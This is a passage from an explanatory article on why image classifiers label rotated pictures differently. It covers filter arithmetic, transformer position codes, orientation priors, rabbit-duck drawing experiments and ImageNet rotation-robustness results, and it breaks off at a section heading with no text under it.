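# Why image classifiers label the same picture differently when it is rotated

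## What rotation does to the numbers a classifier reads

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed set of labels, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". The label with the highest score is its prediction. Many classifiers that label an upright picture correctly give a different label when the picture is rotated, although nothing in the scene has changed. Rotation here means turning the flat picture about its centre, like turning a photograph on a table. It does not include photographing an object from another side, which brings new surfaces into view.

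The errors come from the arithmetic inside the classifier, which depends on the picture's angle, and from the training pictures, nearly all of which are upright.

### From pixels to label scores

A computer stores a greyscale picture as a grid of numbers, one per pixel, where 0 might be black and 1 white. A colour picture has three such grids. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps. The constants in these steps, called weights, come from training. Engineers feed in labelled pictures, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little each time so that the right label scores higher. The early steps turn pixels into features, which are numbers that measure how strongly some pattern is present. The last stage, the readout, turns features into label scores. In the simplest case, it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products, using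 a separate set of weights for each label.

Convolutional networks, the dominant design until about 2020, compute their features with filters. A filter is a small grid of weights. The program lays it over one corner of the picture, multiplies each weight by the value of the pixel underneath, and records the sum of the products. It then slides the filter along by one pixel and repeats, until it has covered the whole picture. The resulting grid of sums is called a feature map. Researchers almost always call this operation convolution, although strictly speaking it is cross-correlation.

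Here is a filter for vertical edges, with a patch of picture that contains such an edge and the same patch after a quarter-turn anticlockwise:

```
  filter          patch         turned patch
-1   0   1      0   0   1       1   1   1
-1   0   1      0   0   1       0   0   0
-1   0   1      0   0   1       0   0   0
```

On the first patch, only the right-hand column contributes to the sum, so the filter's response is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. On the rotated patch, only the top row contributes, so the response is −1 + 0 + 1 = 0, even though the edge is just as sharp.

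The textbook chapter *Convolutions for Images*, from Dive into Deep Learning, repeats this demonstration on a whole picture, a black band between two white ones. A two-pixel filter with weights 1 and −1 marks both vertical edges of the band. Swapping the picture's rows and columns, which here is equivalent to a quarter-turn, makes every output zero. A ten-step training loop that starts from random weights, and is given only the picture and the desired output, learns a similar filter with weights of roughly 1.04 and −0.93, without anyone designing the edge detector or choosing its angle.

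### Why shifts do little harm and turns do more

Suppose a picture is five pixels wide and five high, with three dark columns on the left and two bright ones on the right. Sliding the edge filter across it gives 0, 3, 3 in each row of the feature map. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, each row becomes 3, 3, 0. The response moves with the edge and stays the same size. *Land cover mapping at very high resolution with rotation equivariant CNNs* (2018) explains that a shift by whole pixels moves every small neighbourhood of the picture without changing it, so a filter applied at every position gives the same response at the new location, apart from effects at the border.

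Pooling then discards some of the information about position. A pooling step replaces a block of neighbouring values in the feature map with one value, usually their maximum or average, and a final pooling step may do this for the entire map. In the example, the maximum is 3 before and after the shift. But rotating the five-by-five picture by 90 degrees makes each of its rows uniform, so all nine sums are 0 and the maximum is too. Pooling cannot recover the response because it no longer occurs anywhere in the map.

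Tolerance of shifts is imperfect. Pooling usually thins out the grid too, so a one-pixel shift can change which values survive. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan, 2020) also showed that convolutional networks can pick up an object's absolute position from effects at the picture's border, even when the object is far from it. Small rotations do less damage than a quarter-turn. *CyCNN* (2020) describes pooling as approximately invariant to small rotations as well as small shifts, and the edge filter's response also changes little. On a patch whose brightness rises steadily in one direction, that response falls with the cosine of the angle, so 98% of it remains at 10 degrees, 71% at 45 degrees and none at 90 degrees.

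Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, put the general rule in one line. Write f for the picture, ψ for the filter, ⋆ for the sliding sum and r for a quarter-turn. Then

(r f) ⋆ ψ = r [ f ⋆ (r⁻¹ψ) ].

Filtering a rotated picture with a filter ψ gives the same map as filtering the upright picture with ψ rotated the opposite way, and then rotating the result. An ordinary network applies ψ but may not contain the oppositely rotated copy. A filter that looks the same after every quarter-turn, such as a bright dot with an even dark surround, avoids this problem, but its output carries no information about the direction of an edge.

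Given this rule, one remedy is to include rotated copies of the filter. The table gives the responses of the edge filter and its three rotated copies to the two patches above.

| Filter | Upright patch | Turned patch |
|---|---|---|
| As given | 3 | 0 |
| Turned 90° | 0 | 3 |
| Turned 180° | −3 | 0 |
| Turned 270° | 0 | −3 |
| Largest of the four | 3 | 3 |

The two columns contain the same four responses, shifted down one row, so their maximum does not change. A network therefore tolerates quarter-turns if it has rotated copies of every filter and pools over those copies as well as over positions. *Deep Rotation Equivariant Network* (2017) points out that pooling over the copies straight after the first filters leaves no directional features for later layers, so networks built with rotated filters usually keep the copies separate until near the end.

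An ordinary network may learn rotated copies of some filters, but nothing guarantees that it will learn them all or that the readout will weight them equally. For example, a toy classifier might have two features, the strongest vertical edge and the strongest horizontal edge, and use the first as the score for "picket fence" and the second as the score for "window blind". An upright fence scores 3 for "picket fence" and 0 for "window blind". After a quarter-turn the scores swap, and the classifier labels the picture "window blind". Its filters detect both directions, but the readout assigns them to different labels, which is sensible for upright pictures.

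### Patches and position codes

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which has since displaced the convolutional network in much of image recognition. The transformer cuts the picture into square patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so a picture 224 pixels on a side gives 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 in all. It takes the pixel values of each patch in a fixed order (768 numbers for a colour picture) and multiplies them by a matrix of learned weights to get a list of features. It then adds a position code, a learned list of numbers specific to the patch's place in the picture. In the attention layers that follow, each patch's features take in a weighted mixture of the features of all the others. A final readout produces the label scores.

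Attention on its own ignores the order of the patches, but rotating the picture still changes its results. *Eq.Bot* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robots that act on camera images, works this out for the most favourable case, a quarter-turn that carries the patch grid exactly onto itself. If patch i has pixels xᵢ, the first step computes E(xᵢ) + eᵢ, where E is the learned grid of weights and eᵢ is the position code. After the turn, the patch sits at another place j with its pixels in a new order Pxᵢ, and the network computes E(Pxᵢ) + eⱼ. The features follow the turn in an orderly way only if one fixed operation Q converts the first result into the second for every possible patch. This requires both EP = QE and eⱼ = Qeᵢ, and ordinary training enforces neither. At angles other than quarter-turns, content also crosses from one patch into the next, so no reshuffling of patches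 can reproduce the turned picture.

Leaving out the position codes would not make the classifier immune to rotation, because the pixels inside each patch would still be matched to the weights in a different order. The network would also lose the information about how the patches fit together, so it could no longer distinguish a face from the same patches jumbled up.

Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) measured how much trained transformers rely on the position codes in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*. In four networks with learned codes of the original kind, they isolated a small set of internal features that carry position, about 20 out of 3,840, most of them specific to a band of one or two rows or columns. They then shuffled those features among the patches without changing the picture. Accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, fell by 24 to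 31 percentage points. Shuffling disrupts position more than turning does, so these figures do not estimate how much rotation lowers accuracy. They do show that classification depends on which row and column a patch occupies, and a quarter-turn exchanges rows for columns.

Many recent models instead use rotary codes, which rotate a list of internal numbers, not the picture, by an angle that depends on the patch's row and column. These codes also follow the axes of the frame. Mannes and colleagues found that switching off the row part removes information about rows and leaves information about columns largely intact, and that switching off the column part does the reverse.

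*Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) concludes that exact symmetry is hard to enforce in transformers and instead examines whether a small rotation changes the position codes only a little. This may be what matters for a photograph tilted by a few degrees, but it doesn't help with one turned on its side.

### Quarter-turns and all other angles

A quarter-turn, a rotation by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, moves each pixel of a square picture to a new place without changing its value, so turning the picture back restores it exactly. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) uses quarter-turns in its experiments for this reason. If a classifier labels a square picture differently after a quarter-turn, the angle must be the cause.

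Rotating a picture by an angle that isn't a multiple of 90 degrees damages it slightly, especially its fine texture. To fill each pixel of the rotated picture, a program calculates which point of the original belongs there. That point nearly always falls between pixels, so the program must interpolate. It can copy the nearest pixel, which makes straight edges jagged, or take a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels, which blurs the edges. For example, averaging gives a point halfway between a 0 and a 1 the value 0.5.

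Rotating a square picture by 45 degrees also pushes about 17% of its area outside the frame, where it is lost, and leaves gaps of the same total size at the frame's corners. Filling the gaps with black is easy, but it produces a shape that hardly ever occurs in photographs. Cropping avoids the gaps. Woehrer (2026), in *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, rotates each photograph on an enlarged canvas, cuts out the largest upright rectangle that contains no gaps, and resizes it for the network. For a square picture, this discards half the area at 45 degrees and a quarter of it at only 10 degrees, so the network receives an enlarged middle without whatever was near the edge.

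These side effects can change an output by themselves. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) includes experiments with a canonicaliser, a component that estimates a picture's angle and turns it upright before classification. Its estimates varied with rotation in part because corner pixels had left the field of view. A test at 30 degrees therefore measures the combined effect of the angle, some blurring and some missing content, which are hard to separate unless the experimenter controls for the last two.

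### Upright pictures and turned training copies

An orientation prior is the unequal frequency with which things appear at different angles in the training pictures. People usually take photographs with the camera level, of animals on their feet and cars on their wheels. A network trained on such pictures gains nothing from a filter for upside-down faces. Training on pictures that showed all angles equally often would push it towards treating all angles alike. *Objaverse* (2022) describes a persistent bias of this kind in ImageNet and similar collections, whose subjects mostly face the camera in a standard pose. That paper tests unusual viewpoints of three-dimensional objects, which is a separate problem from rotating a picture, but photographers' habits contribute to both.

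An orientation cue is anything in a picture that reveals its angle. *Seeing Isn't Orienting* (2025), a test of models that answer questions about pictures, lists the obvious ones: people standing upright, wheels on the ground, and text that reads from left to right. Other cues are unrelated to the scene, such as the black corners that rotation can leave. The JPEG format adds a less visible cue because it stores a photograph in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which leaves a faint grid. Rotating the photograph rotates the grid, and Woehrer found that some networks trained to estimate angles relied on it.

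The usual remedy is rotation augmentation, which means training on randomly rotated copies of the pictures with their labels unchanged. According to *Grids*, a chapter of the textbook Geometric Deep Learning, augmentation is a pragmatic way to handle changes that convolution does not, such as small rotations, while barely changing the network, but it provably requires more examples than building the symmetry into the network. Augmentation also assumes that the correct label is the same at every angle used.

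### Invariance, equivariance and being right at most angles

Let x be a picture, g a rotation, gx the turned picture and f the function that the classifier computes. The classifier is rotation-invariant if

f(gx) = f(x)

for every picture and every rotation in some agreed set, such as the quarter-turns. The set of all rotated versions of one picture is its orbit. Under quarter-turns an orbit has at most four members, and in steps of one degree at most 360. Invariance means that the output is constant along each orbit.

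A function is rotation-equivariant if

f(gx) = g f(x),

so that turning the picture and then computing gives the same result as computing first and then turning the result. The area of a triangle is invariant when the triangle turns. Its centre is equivariant, since it travels round with the triangle. On the right-hand side, g stands for whatever a rotation does to the output, which need not look like a turned picture. In the table of four filters it moves every response down one row. Invariance is the special case in which g does nothing to the output. Cohen and Welling argue that equivariance is the more useful property inside a network, because features that are already invariant cannot reveal whether the parts of an object are in the right arrangement. A common plan is to have equivariant features and an invariant readout.

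Both properties differ from accuracy. A program that answers "cat" to everything is perfectly invariant, even though it mislabels every picture of anything else. A classifier that mislabels every picture at 18 of the 360 whole-degree angles has an average accuracy of 95% over those angles, but it is not invariant on any picture. *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping* (2022) reports worst-case accuracy alongside the average, counting a picture as misclassified if the classifier gets it wrong at any angle, tested in one-degree steps. The classifier with 95% average accuracy would score zero on this measure. *REViT* (2026) uses a measure called prediction consistency, the share of pictures whose top label stays the same after rotation, whether or not that label is correct.

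A classifier can label every rotated version of an image correctly and still not be invariant, because its scores can change without changing the label. In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on handwritten digits at all four quarter-turns, leaving out the 9 because a turned 9 looks like a 6. A network with ordinary weights and rotation augmentation reached 94.0% accuracy, and one with invariance built into its weights reached 94.6%. The researchers also measured how much the raw label scores changed when a digit was turned, using half the squared distance between the two lists of scores, averaged. The result was 0 for the built-in design and 98.6 for the augmented network. They also compared maps of the pixels that mattered most to each decision, after turning the maps back to a common angle. The maps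 matched perfectly for the built-in design but had a similarity of only 0.17 for the augmented network, which had apparently learned separate features for each orientation.

These were five-layer networks without convolution that classified tiny black-and-white digits, and the size of the gap may not carry over to large classifiers of photographs. The reason for the gap is more general, because augmentation trains a network for low average error on the rotated training pictures, and a function can achieve that without being symmetric, as *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) explains. The same paper describes a network trained on rotated digits whose outputs became steadier across quarter-turns of digits but less steady across quarter-turns of clothing pictures, which were not in its training data. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image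 transformations?* (2018) reports a similar limit for shifts, with augmentation helping mainly on pictures prepared in the same way as the training set.

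## The rabbit-duck drawing

In October 1892 the German humour magazine Fliegende Blätter printed a drawing of an animal's head that can be seen equally well as a rabbit or a duck. MathWorld's *Rabbit-Duck Illusion* traces its reuse to Harper's Weekly a month later, and then to the American psychologist Joseph Jastrow, who used it in 1899 to argue that perception depends on mental activity as well as on the stimulus. The duck looks left and the rabbit looks right, so the same two long shapes form the duck's bill and the rabbit's ears. Rotating the drawing a quarter-turn clockwise points these shapes upwards, where a rabbit's ears usually are.

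In March 2019 Janelle Shane, a research scientist in optics, submitted the drawing to Google's Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labeling service. The service labeled it "rabbit", and then "duck" when Shane rotated it (Packt Hub, 2019). Max Woolf, a data scientist at BuzzFeed, then tested this more systematically with a Python script that rotated the drawing and requested a new prediction for each rotation (*optillusion-animation*, the test's public repository). Woolf turned the results into an animation that shows the label changing with the angle.

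### Is either label wrong?

Woolf tentatively suggested that Google had not used much rotation augmentation, or that the ducks and rabbits in its training pictures had an orientation bias. Many Reddit users also suspected a bias. Others replied that the drawing has no right answer, so neither label could be a mistake. Packt Hub quotes one of them, who saw the service's ability to find both animals as a strength.

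The objection is correct, so the experiment cannot measure an error rate. But ambiguity alone doesn't explain why the label changes with the angle. If the outline were equally typical of ducks and rabbits at every angle, we would not expect the label to depend on the angle. An orientation prior in the training pictures would explain the link, but Woolf could not confirm that Google's pictures had one, because customers see only the labels that the service returns.

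### How an orientation prior can flip a label

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a label after taking the evidence into account. Let o be the outline at one particular angle. For a choice between two animals,

P(duck | o) = P(o | duck) P(duck) / [ P(o | duck) P(duck) + P(o | rabbit) P(rabbit) ].

P(o | duck) is the share of duck pictures that contain the outline at that angle, and P(duck) is the share of duck pictures among all pictures of either animal. Training that rewards correct labels pushes a classifier's scores towards these probabilities.

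The numbers in the following table are invented. In this example, ducks and rabbits are equally common overall, so P(duck) and P(rabbit) are both one half and cancel out.

| Outline | Per 10,000 duck pictures | Per 10,000 rabbit pictures | Probability of duck |
|---|---|---|---|
| At angle A | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| At angle B | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| At either angle, after augmentation | 4.5 | 5.5 | 45% |

The probability of duck is 8 / (8 + 2), or 80%, at angle A and 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, at angle B. The best label changes from "duck" to "rabbit" although the outline is the same. A classifier that ignored the angle would make more mistakes on pictures like these.

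The last row shows the effect of augmentation. If A and B are half a turn apart, and training turns each picture upside down with a probability of one half, the outline would occur equally often at both angles within each class, at the average of the two original rates. The probability of duck would then be 45% at both angles. The classifier would answer "rabbit" each time, but only by a narrow margin, because the drawing would still be ambiguous.

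The label also depends on how common each animal is in the collection. The odds of duck against rabbit equal the ratio of the two rates multiplied by the ratio of ducks to rabbits. With the invented rates, the label flips only if the collection has more than one duck for every four rabbits and fewer than nine ducks for every rabbit.

The same arithmetic explains why the label of an ambiguous drawing changes so easily. Going from A to B divides the odds of duck by 36, from 4 to 1 down to 1 to 9. A clear photograph of a duck, with feathers, water and webbed feet, might start at 10,000 to 1. Dividing by 36 would still leave odds of about 278 to 1, so the label would stay "duck". Woolf's explanation and the Reddit objection are therefore compatible, because the ambiguity brings the odds close enough to even for the orientation prior to change the label.

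This describes an ideal classifier that has learned the right frequencies. For pictures at angles that rarely occur in training, the frequencies are close to zero for every label, so Bayes' rule gives little guidance. A network still produces scores for these pictures, which depend on whatever its filters or patch weights compute.

### Rotation compared with other changes

Google's service was one classifier tested on one drawing. In *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images*, Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch (2024) collected 29 bistable images, which a viewer can see in two ways but not both at once. They changed each picture's brightness, tint, resolution and angle, with rotations every 10 degrees, and tested 12 models from six families.

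Most of these were vision-language models, which take pictures as input and produce text. To use them as classifiers, the researchers gave each model a picture with two candidate labels, such as "a duck" and "a rabbit", and measured the probability the model assigned to each. The others were CLIP models, which are trained to match pictures with their captions. Many vision-language models reuse the part of CLIP that processes images.

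Changing the brightness, tint or resolution had little effect on most models. Rotation changed the probabilities considerably more, and for the rabbit-duck drawings the changes usually followed a similar pattern across models. This similarity is consistent with a bias common to many collections of photographs, but it is weaker evidence than 12 independent models agreeing would be, because several of the models use CLIP to process pictures and may inherit its behaviour.

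The results also complicate Woolf's suggestion about augmentation. CLIP varied most under rotation, although Panagopoulou and colleagues note that its training included minor rotations. mPLUG-Owl, which was also trained with rotation augmentation, was the most sensitive of the models that generate text. In the Bayes example, slightly tilting the training pictures averages the frequencies only over neighbouring angles, so the frequencies at distant angles still differ.

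The wording of the labels also had a large effect. For the unrotated drawings, the average probability of duck across the models was about 61% with the original labels and 81% with synonyms. In two of the model families, the larger versions' answers varied less under rotation than the smaller versions' did, which the researchers attribute to a stronger influence from the language part of the model. Steady answers alone are therefore not evidence of better vision, because the model may be relying less on the picture.

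### One degree at a time

Steps of 10 degrees are too coarse to show how suddenly an answer changes. In *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) rotated the Harper's Weekly version of the drawing in steps of one degree. (MLLM stands for multimodal large language model, here another name for a vision-language model.) They placed the drawing on a white background so rotation left no black corners. They asked each model to list every animal in the image, began its answer with "I see a", and recorded the probabilities of the word fragments that could come next, such as the beginnings of "bird" and "rabbit".

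The main tests used five models from the LLaVA family, all of which process pictures with the same version of CLIP. With the drawing at its original angle, all five favoured the duck. A slight tilt made the rabbit more probable, although the angle and abruptness of the change differed between models. Results for four models outside the family also changed with the angle, but less uniformly.

The rabbit-duck drawing is famous, so the models may have been trained on it, along with text about ducks and rabbits. None of them called it an illusion when the researchers asked for a general description, but that doesn't rule out some memory of it. The researchers therefore made new pictures using visual anagrams, a technique that Geng, Park and Owens introduced in 2024.

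The technique relies on a diffusion model, a program that makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step, guided by a written description. To make an anagram, the program estimates the noise twice at each step, once for the upright picture using the first description and once for the rotated picture using the second. It rotates the second estimate back, combines it with the first and subtracts the combined estimate from the picture, which gradually fits both descriptions. Takatsuki and colleagues used the descriptions "drawing of a duck head" and "drawing of a rabbit head", with the two views a quarter-turn apart.

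The researchers generated 100 candidate pictures. They showed each one to a separate model, GPT-5-nano, five times in each position, and kept the 50 that it identified as a duck-like bird at least four times in one position and as a rabbit at least four times in the other.

For each model and picture, the team fitted a logistic curve to the relative probability of duck,

p(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − θ₀))),

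where θ is the angle, θ₀ is the angle at which both animals are equally probable, and k sets how steeply the answer changes. Under this curve, each extra degree multiplies the odds of duck by the same factor. The researchers rejected a fit if the probability changed by less than 0.15 over the whole range of angles, if the curve was too flat, or if too few measurements lay clearly on either side of the change.

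Of the 50 pictures, 40 to 44 produced an acceptable reversal in the LLaVA models, and 37 to 41 did in the other four models. These counts show that the reversal doesn't require a famous picture and that it occurs in models built in different ways. They don't estimate how often an arbitrary drawing would change its label, because another model had already selected these pictures for changing theirs.

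The team also looked for the change inside the LLaVA models, which process the picture in patches. The researchers read each patch's intermediate features as if they were about to produce a word, and used the results to sort some patches into "bird" and "rabbit" groups. As the drawing rotated, the difference between the number of bird patches and rabbit patches broadly followed the model's final preference, especially between −5 and 5 degrees. In a separate test on the unrotated drawing, setting the features of one animal's patches to zero reduced that animal's probability to almost nothing.

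This suggests that rotation acts mainly on the image features, before the language part chooses a word. In a frame 336 pixels wide with 14-pixel patches, a 5-degree turn moves the midpoint of each edge by about 15 pixels, roughly the width of one patch, and moves points nearer the centre by less. Such a small shift can reverse the answer because the evidence for the two animals was already nearly balanced.

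### What the control pictures rule out

For each anagram, Takatsuki and colleagues made a control picture in a matching style, with a complete duck and a complete rabbit side by side. When they rotated these controls through the same range of angles, no comparable reversal occurred. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model they describe in most detail, the duck remained the more probable first answer throughout. The five LLaVA models also listed both animals. Of the probability they assigned to their most likely answers, at least 98% went to lists with more than one animal. For the anagrams, that share was at most 12% at the angle where the two readings were balanced.

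The controls make several simple explanations unlikely. Rotation slightly blurs fine lines and adds white corners, but it did the same to the controls without swapping "duck" for "rabbit". A general tendency to label tilted drawings as rabbits can't explain the reversal either. The models also tend to name only one animal in an anagram, but not because they are unable to name two.

The controls are less informative about ordinary pictures. A drawing with two complete animals contains strong evidence for both at every angle, so it cannot show whether a lone duck would keep its label when turned. The researchers made duck-only and rabbit-only pictures, but used them to test written hints, not rotation. The controls also cannot separate a learned orientation prior from other effects of angle on a network's arithmetic. Separating these would require counting the angles at which ducks and rabbits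 appear in the training pictures, or retraining a model on pictures with a different mix of angles.

A written hint changes what a model expects without changing the picture. Adding "It starts with 'r'" or "It's Easter" to the question raised the probability of "rabbit" for the ambiguous drawings. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, hints about the first letter gave the hinted animal a probability of 23% to 43% on the anagrams, but only 3% to 5% on pictures that showed just the other animal. The odds in the Bayes example behave the same way, since a factor large enough to decide a balanced case hardly affects a clear one.

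### People turn the picture too

How people label an ambiguous drawing also depends on its angle. Moreno Sánchez, Aznar Casanova and Torro Alves (2016), in *How does the mind handle uncertainty in ambiguous figures?*, briefly showed observers 17 rotations of one ambiguous figure and asked for a quick response. The probability that observers assigned a version to a category depended on how close it came to a typical example, and their uncertainty changed gradually with orientation. When the figure provided little information, the context and differences between observers influenced the answer more than the figure's physical properties did.

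Takatsuki and colleagues think this pattern resembles the reversals in their models, but only the answers are similar. A person looking at a still drawing also switches between the two animals over time, whereas the models received each picture only once. People also differ from one another. *Do ambiguous images provide psychological insights?* describes a survey of nearly 4,000 members of the public in which men were more likely than women to report a duck, and older people were more likely to report a rabbit. Because people vary so much, a changed label for this drawing is poor evidence that a classifier is defective.

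Visual anagrams let psychologists change what a picture shows while keeping its pixels. Neuroscience News' *AI Images That Change When Rotated Reveal How the Mind Sees* describes how Tal Boger and Chaz Firestone of Johns Hopkins University used them to study how people respond to the real-world size of things. A bear and a butterfly normally differ in shape, colour and texture as well as size, so any of these could explain a difference in people's responses. Boger and Firestone used one picture that looks like a bear at one angle and a butterfly at another. When participants adjusted the picture to its ideal size, they made the bear larger than the butterfly. Across five experiments, many but not all of the known effects of real-world size persisted.

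*Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images* applies the method to the difference between animals and objects, using pictures such as a dog that becomes a boot when rotated. In its eight experiments, whether a picture appeared to show an animal or an object affected participants' perception, attention and working memory, even though the pixels were the same.

Rotating a picture moves its pixels, however, so the visual input can differ even when the pixels are identical. In one of Boger and Firestone's tasks, people see two pictures of different sizes and quickly judge which picture is larger. The task tests whether the real size of the depicted objects interferes with that judgment. *Centre-of-Mass Confounds Contribute to Familiar Size Stroop Effects* argues that differences in where the pictures' visual mass lies contribute to this interference. The critique applies only to this task and these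 pictures.

The same caution applies even more to a network. Its filters respond differently to an edge when the edge is rotated, so its responses to two views of an anagram can differ as early as the first layer. A classifier needs some such difference to give both views their intended labels, because a perfectly rotation-invariant classifier would label them the same.

A related test rearranges the parts of a picture without rotating them. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, made pairs of pictures from the same 16 square patches, arranged to show, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. Two vision transformers with similar accuracy on ImageNet, 76% and 75%, recognised both pictures in 24% and 78% of the pairs, respectively. The first was trained only on labelled photographs,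 and the second on pictures matched with text. Classifiers that do equally well on ordinary photographs can therefore differ greatly in how much they use the arrangement of parts. Because the patches are not rotated, the results do not predict which network copes better with rotation.

### Street photographs in the same service

If ambiguity were the only cause, Google's service should have labelled pictures with an obvious subject consistently. In *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images*, Apte, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2019) tested the service on 100 street-view photographs. They rotated each photograph through a full circle in three-degree steps and compared the labels at every step with those for the original.

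Cloud Vision returns several labels for a picture, each with a confidence score, so the researchers measured how much of the original list remained after rotation. They weighted each original label in proportion to its confidence, with the weights adding up to 100. A label that remained counted in full if its confidence had not fallen, and proportionally less if it had. A missing label counted as zero. The error was 100 minus the total. In their worked example, five of eight labels remain with a combined value of 63.78, so the error is 36.22.

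Even small rotations reduced the number of high-confidence labels, and large ones removed most of them. One photograph's top label changed from "landmark" when upright to "architecture" at 120 degrees, and another's changed from "metropolitan area" to "architecture" at 315 degrees. When the researchers used a separate network to estimate each photograph's angle and turn it upright before submitting it, most of the original labels returned with similar confidence.

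Street scenes do not have two competing interpretations, as the rabbit-duck drawing does, so that kind of ambiguity cannot explain these changes. The photographs do not show how often the service was wrong, though, because the measure counts any replacement of an original label as a complete loss, even if the new label is a near-synonym. "Architecture", for example, is a less specific description of a landmark but still a true one.

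The method of rotation adds a second complication. Apte and colleagues filled the space around each rotated photograph with black, so both the angle and the frame were unusual. Their correction removed the black when it turned the photograph upright, so the recovery of the labels does not show whether the angle, the black border or both had changed them. A cleaner test would rotate square photographs by quarter-turns, which need no filling, and give each photograph an agreed label to distinguish vaguer answers from wrong ones.

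## Ordinary photographs, tilted and turned

Every photograph in ImageNet has an agreed label, so a test on ImageNet can count wrong answers, not just changed ones. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated and shifted ImageNet photographs by small amounts and measured how often a standard classifier still gave the correct label. Fawzi and Frossard had noticed in 2015 that such changes can cause errors in networks trained on small pictures. Engstrom and colleagues searched systematically for the worst combination of rotation and shift for each photograph, which lowered accuracy far more than a random combination did.

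### Random angles and worst angles

The ImageNet classifier was a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers. The researchers rotated each test photograph by up to 30 degrees either way, shifted it by up to about 10% of its size in each direction, and filled the gaps with black.

In the random test, the researchers gave each photograph one random combination of rotation and shift. In the search, they tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, two degrees apart, with five horizontal and five vertical shifts. A photograph counted as correct only if the classifier labelled it correctly at every combination.

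| Change to the photograph | Accuracy at a random setting | Accuracy at the worst setting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Shift only | 73.2% | 60.4% |
| Rotation only | 67.9% | 45.0% |
| Rotation and shift | 63.4% | 31.4% |

A random tilt therefore lowers accuracy by about 8 percentage points, and the worst tilt lowers it by 31. The 31 angles include zero, so the 45.0% includes only photographs that the classifier also labels correctly when upright. Of the photographs it labels correctly when upright, the classifier mislabels about two in five at some angle within 30 degrees.

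The random figure better reflects how the classifier performs when the camera is held carelessly, and the worst-case figure better reflects how it performs when someone who wants to mislead it can choose the angle. The two figures differ so much because the classifier mislabels most photographs at only a small share of the settings, although it mislabels a significant minority at a fifth of them or more.

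The drop was steeper on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-pixel-wide photographs in ten categories. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 75.4% at a random angle and 24.7% at the worst one. For handwritten digits the figures were 99.3%, 95.7% and 71.0%.

### Why the failing angles are scattered

For 50 random ImageNet photographs, Engstrom and colleagues marked which of the 31 angles led to a wrong label. The classifier could mislabel a photograph at one angle, label it correctly at a larger one, and then mislabel it again at an even larger one.

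The margin helps to explain this pattern. It is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label, so the classifier is wrong whenever the margin is negative. Suppose the margin shrinks steadily as a photograph tilts, but also has a ripple that goes up and down from one angle to the next. With invented numbers:

| Angle | 0° | 5° | 10° | 15° | 20° | 25° | 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
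| Steady part | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Ripple | 0 | −1.0 | +1.0 | −3.0 | +2.0 | −2.0 | +0.5 |
| Margin | 4.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | −0.5 | 4.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

This classifier is wrong at 15 and 25 degrees but right at 20 and 30. Without the ripple, it would be right at every angle shown. If the steady part also fell faster, the classifier would be right up to some angle and wrong at every larger one.

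An orientation prior would mainly affect the steady part. A network presumably trains on fewer photographs tilted by 25 degrees than by 15. But it is hard to see why photographs tilted by 20 degrees would be much more common than those tilted by either 15 or 25. The prior can bring the margin close to zero, but something else has to produce the ripple.

A second experiment suggests that the network's error score rises and falls repeatedly as the setting changes. The researchers started from a random setting and took 200 small steps, each in the direction that most increased the error score. This method would find the worst setting if the score rose smoothly to a single peak. It lowered accuracy only to 63.1%, while trying ten random settings lowered it to 47.8%. Plots of the error score for individual photographs showed many small peaks, where a step-by-step search gets stuck.

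### What cropping and borders contribute

Classifiers often mislabel rotated photographs even when no part of the object leaves the frame. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by placing the photographs on a larger black canvas, which kept the whole picture in view, and training new networks on these pictures. Accuracy was 73.6% on upright ImageNet photographs but only 23.8% at the worst angle, well below the 45.0% in the original test.

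The failures therefore occur even when no content is missing. But the canvas may have made the test harder in other ways. Accuracy under the worst shift, which involves no rotation, also fell, from 60.4% to 28.0%. On a canvas, the outline of the photograph moves and tilts against the black background, and standard training includes no tilted outlines. The lower accuracy on the canvas is therefore probably not a purer measure of the effect of angle.

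How the gaps are filled also matters. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, the researchers trained some networks on rotated and shifted pictures with black gaps, and others on rotated and shifted pictures with gaps filled by mirroring the nearby content. They then tested each network on both kinds of picture.

| Filling in training | Random setting, black | Random setting, mirrored | Worst setting, black | Worst setting, mirrored |
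|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 91.1% | 87.7% | 59.9% | 40.6% |
| Mirrored | 88.4% | 91.1% | 41.5% | 54.0% |
| Both, alternating at random | 91.0% | 91.3% | 57.0% | 52.6% |

Over the same range of angles and shifts, a kind of border the network wasn't trained on lowers accuracy by about 3 points when the angle and shift are chosen at random, and by 12 to 19 points when they are the worst in the range. Results from studies that fill the gaps differently are therefore hard to compare, even when the angles match. Training on both kinds of filling removes most of the problem, but images in use could still have a third kind.

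### Three remedies and their prices

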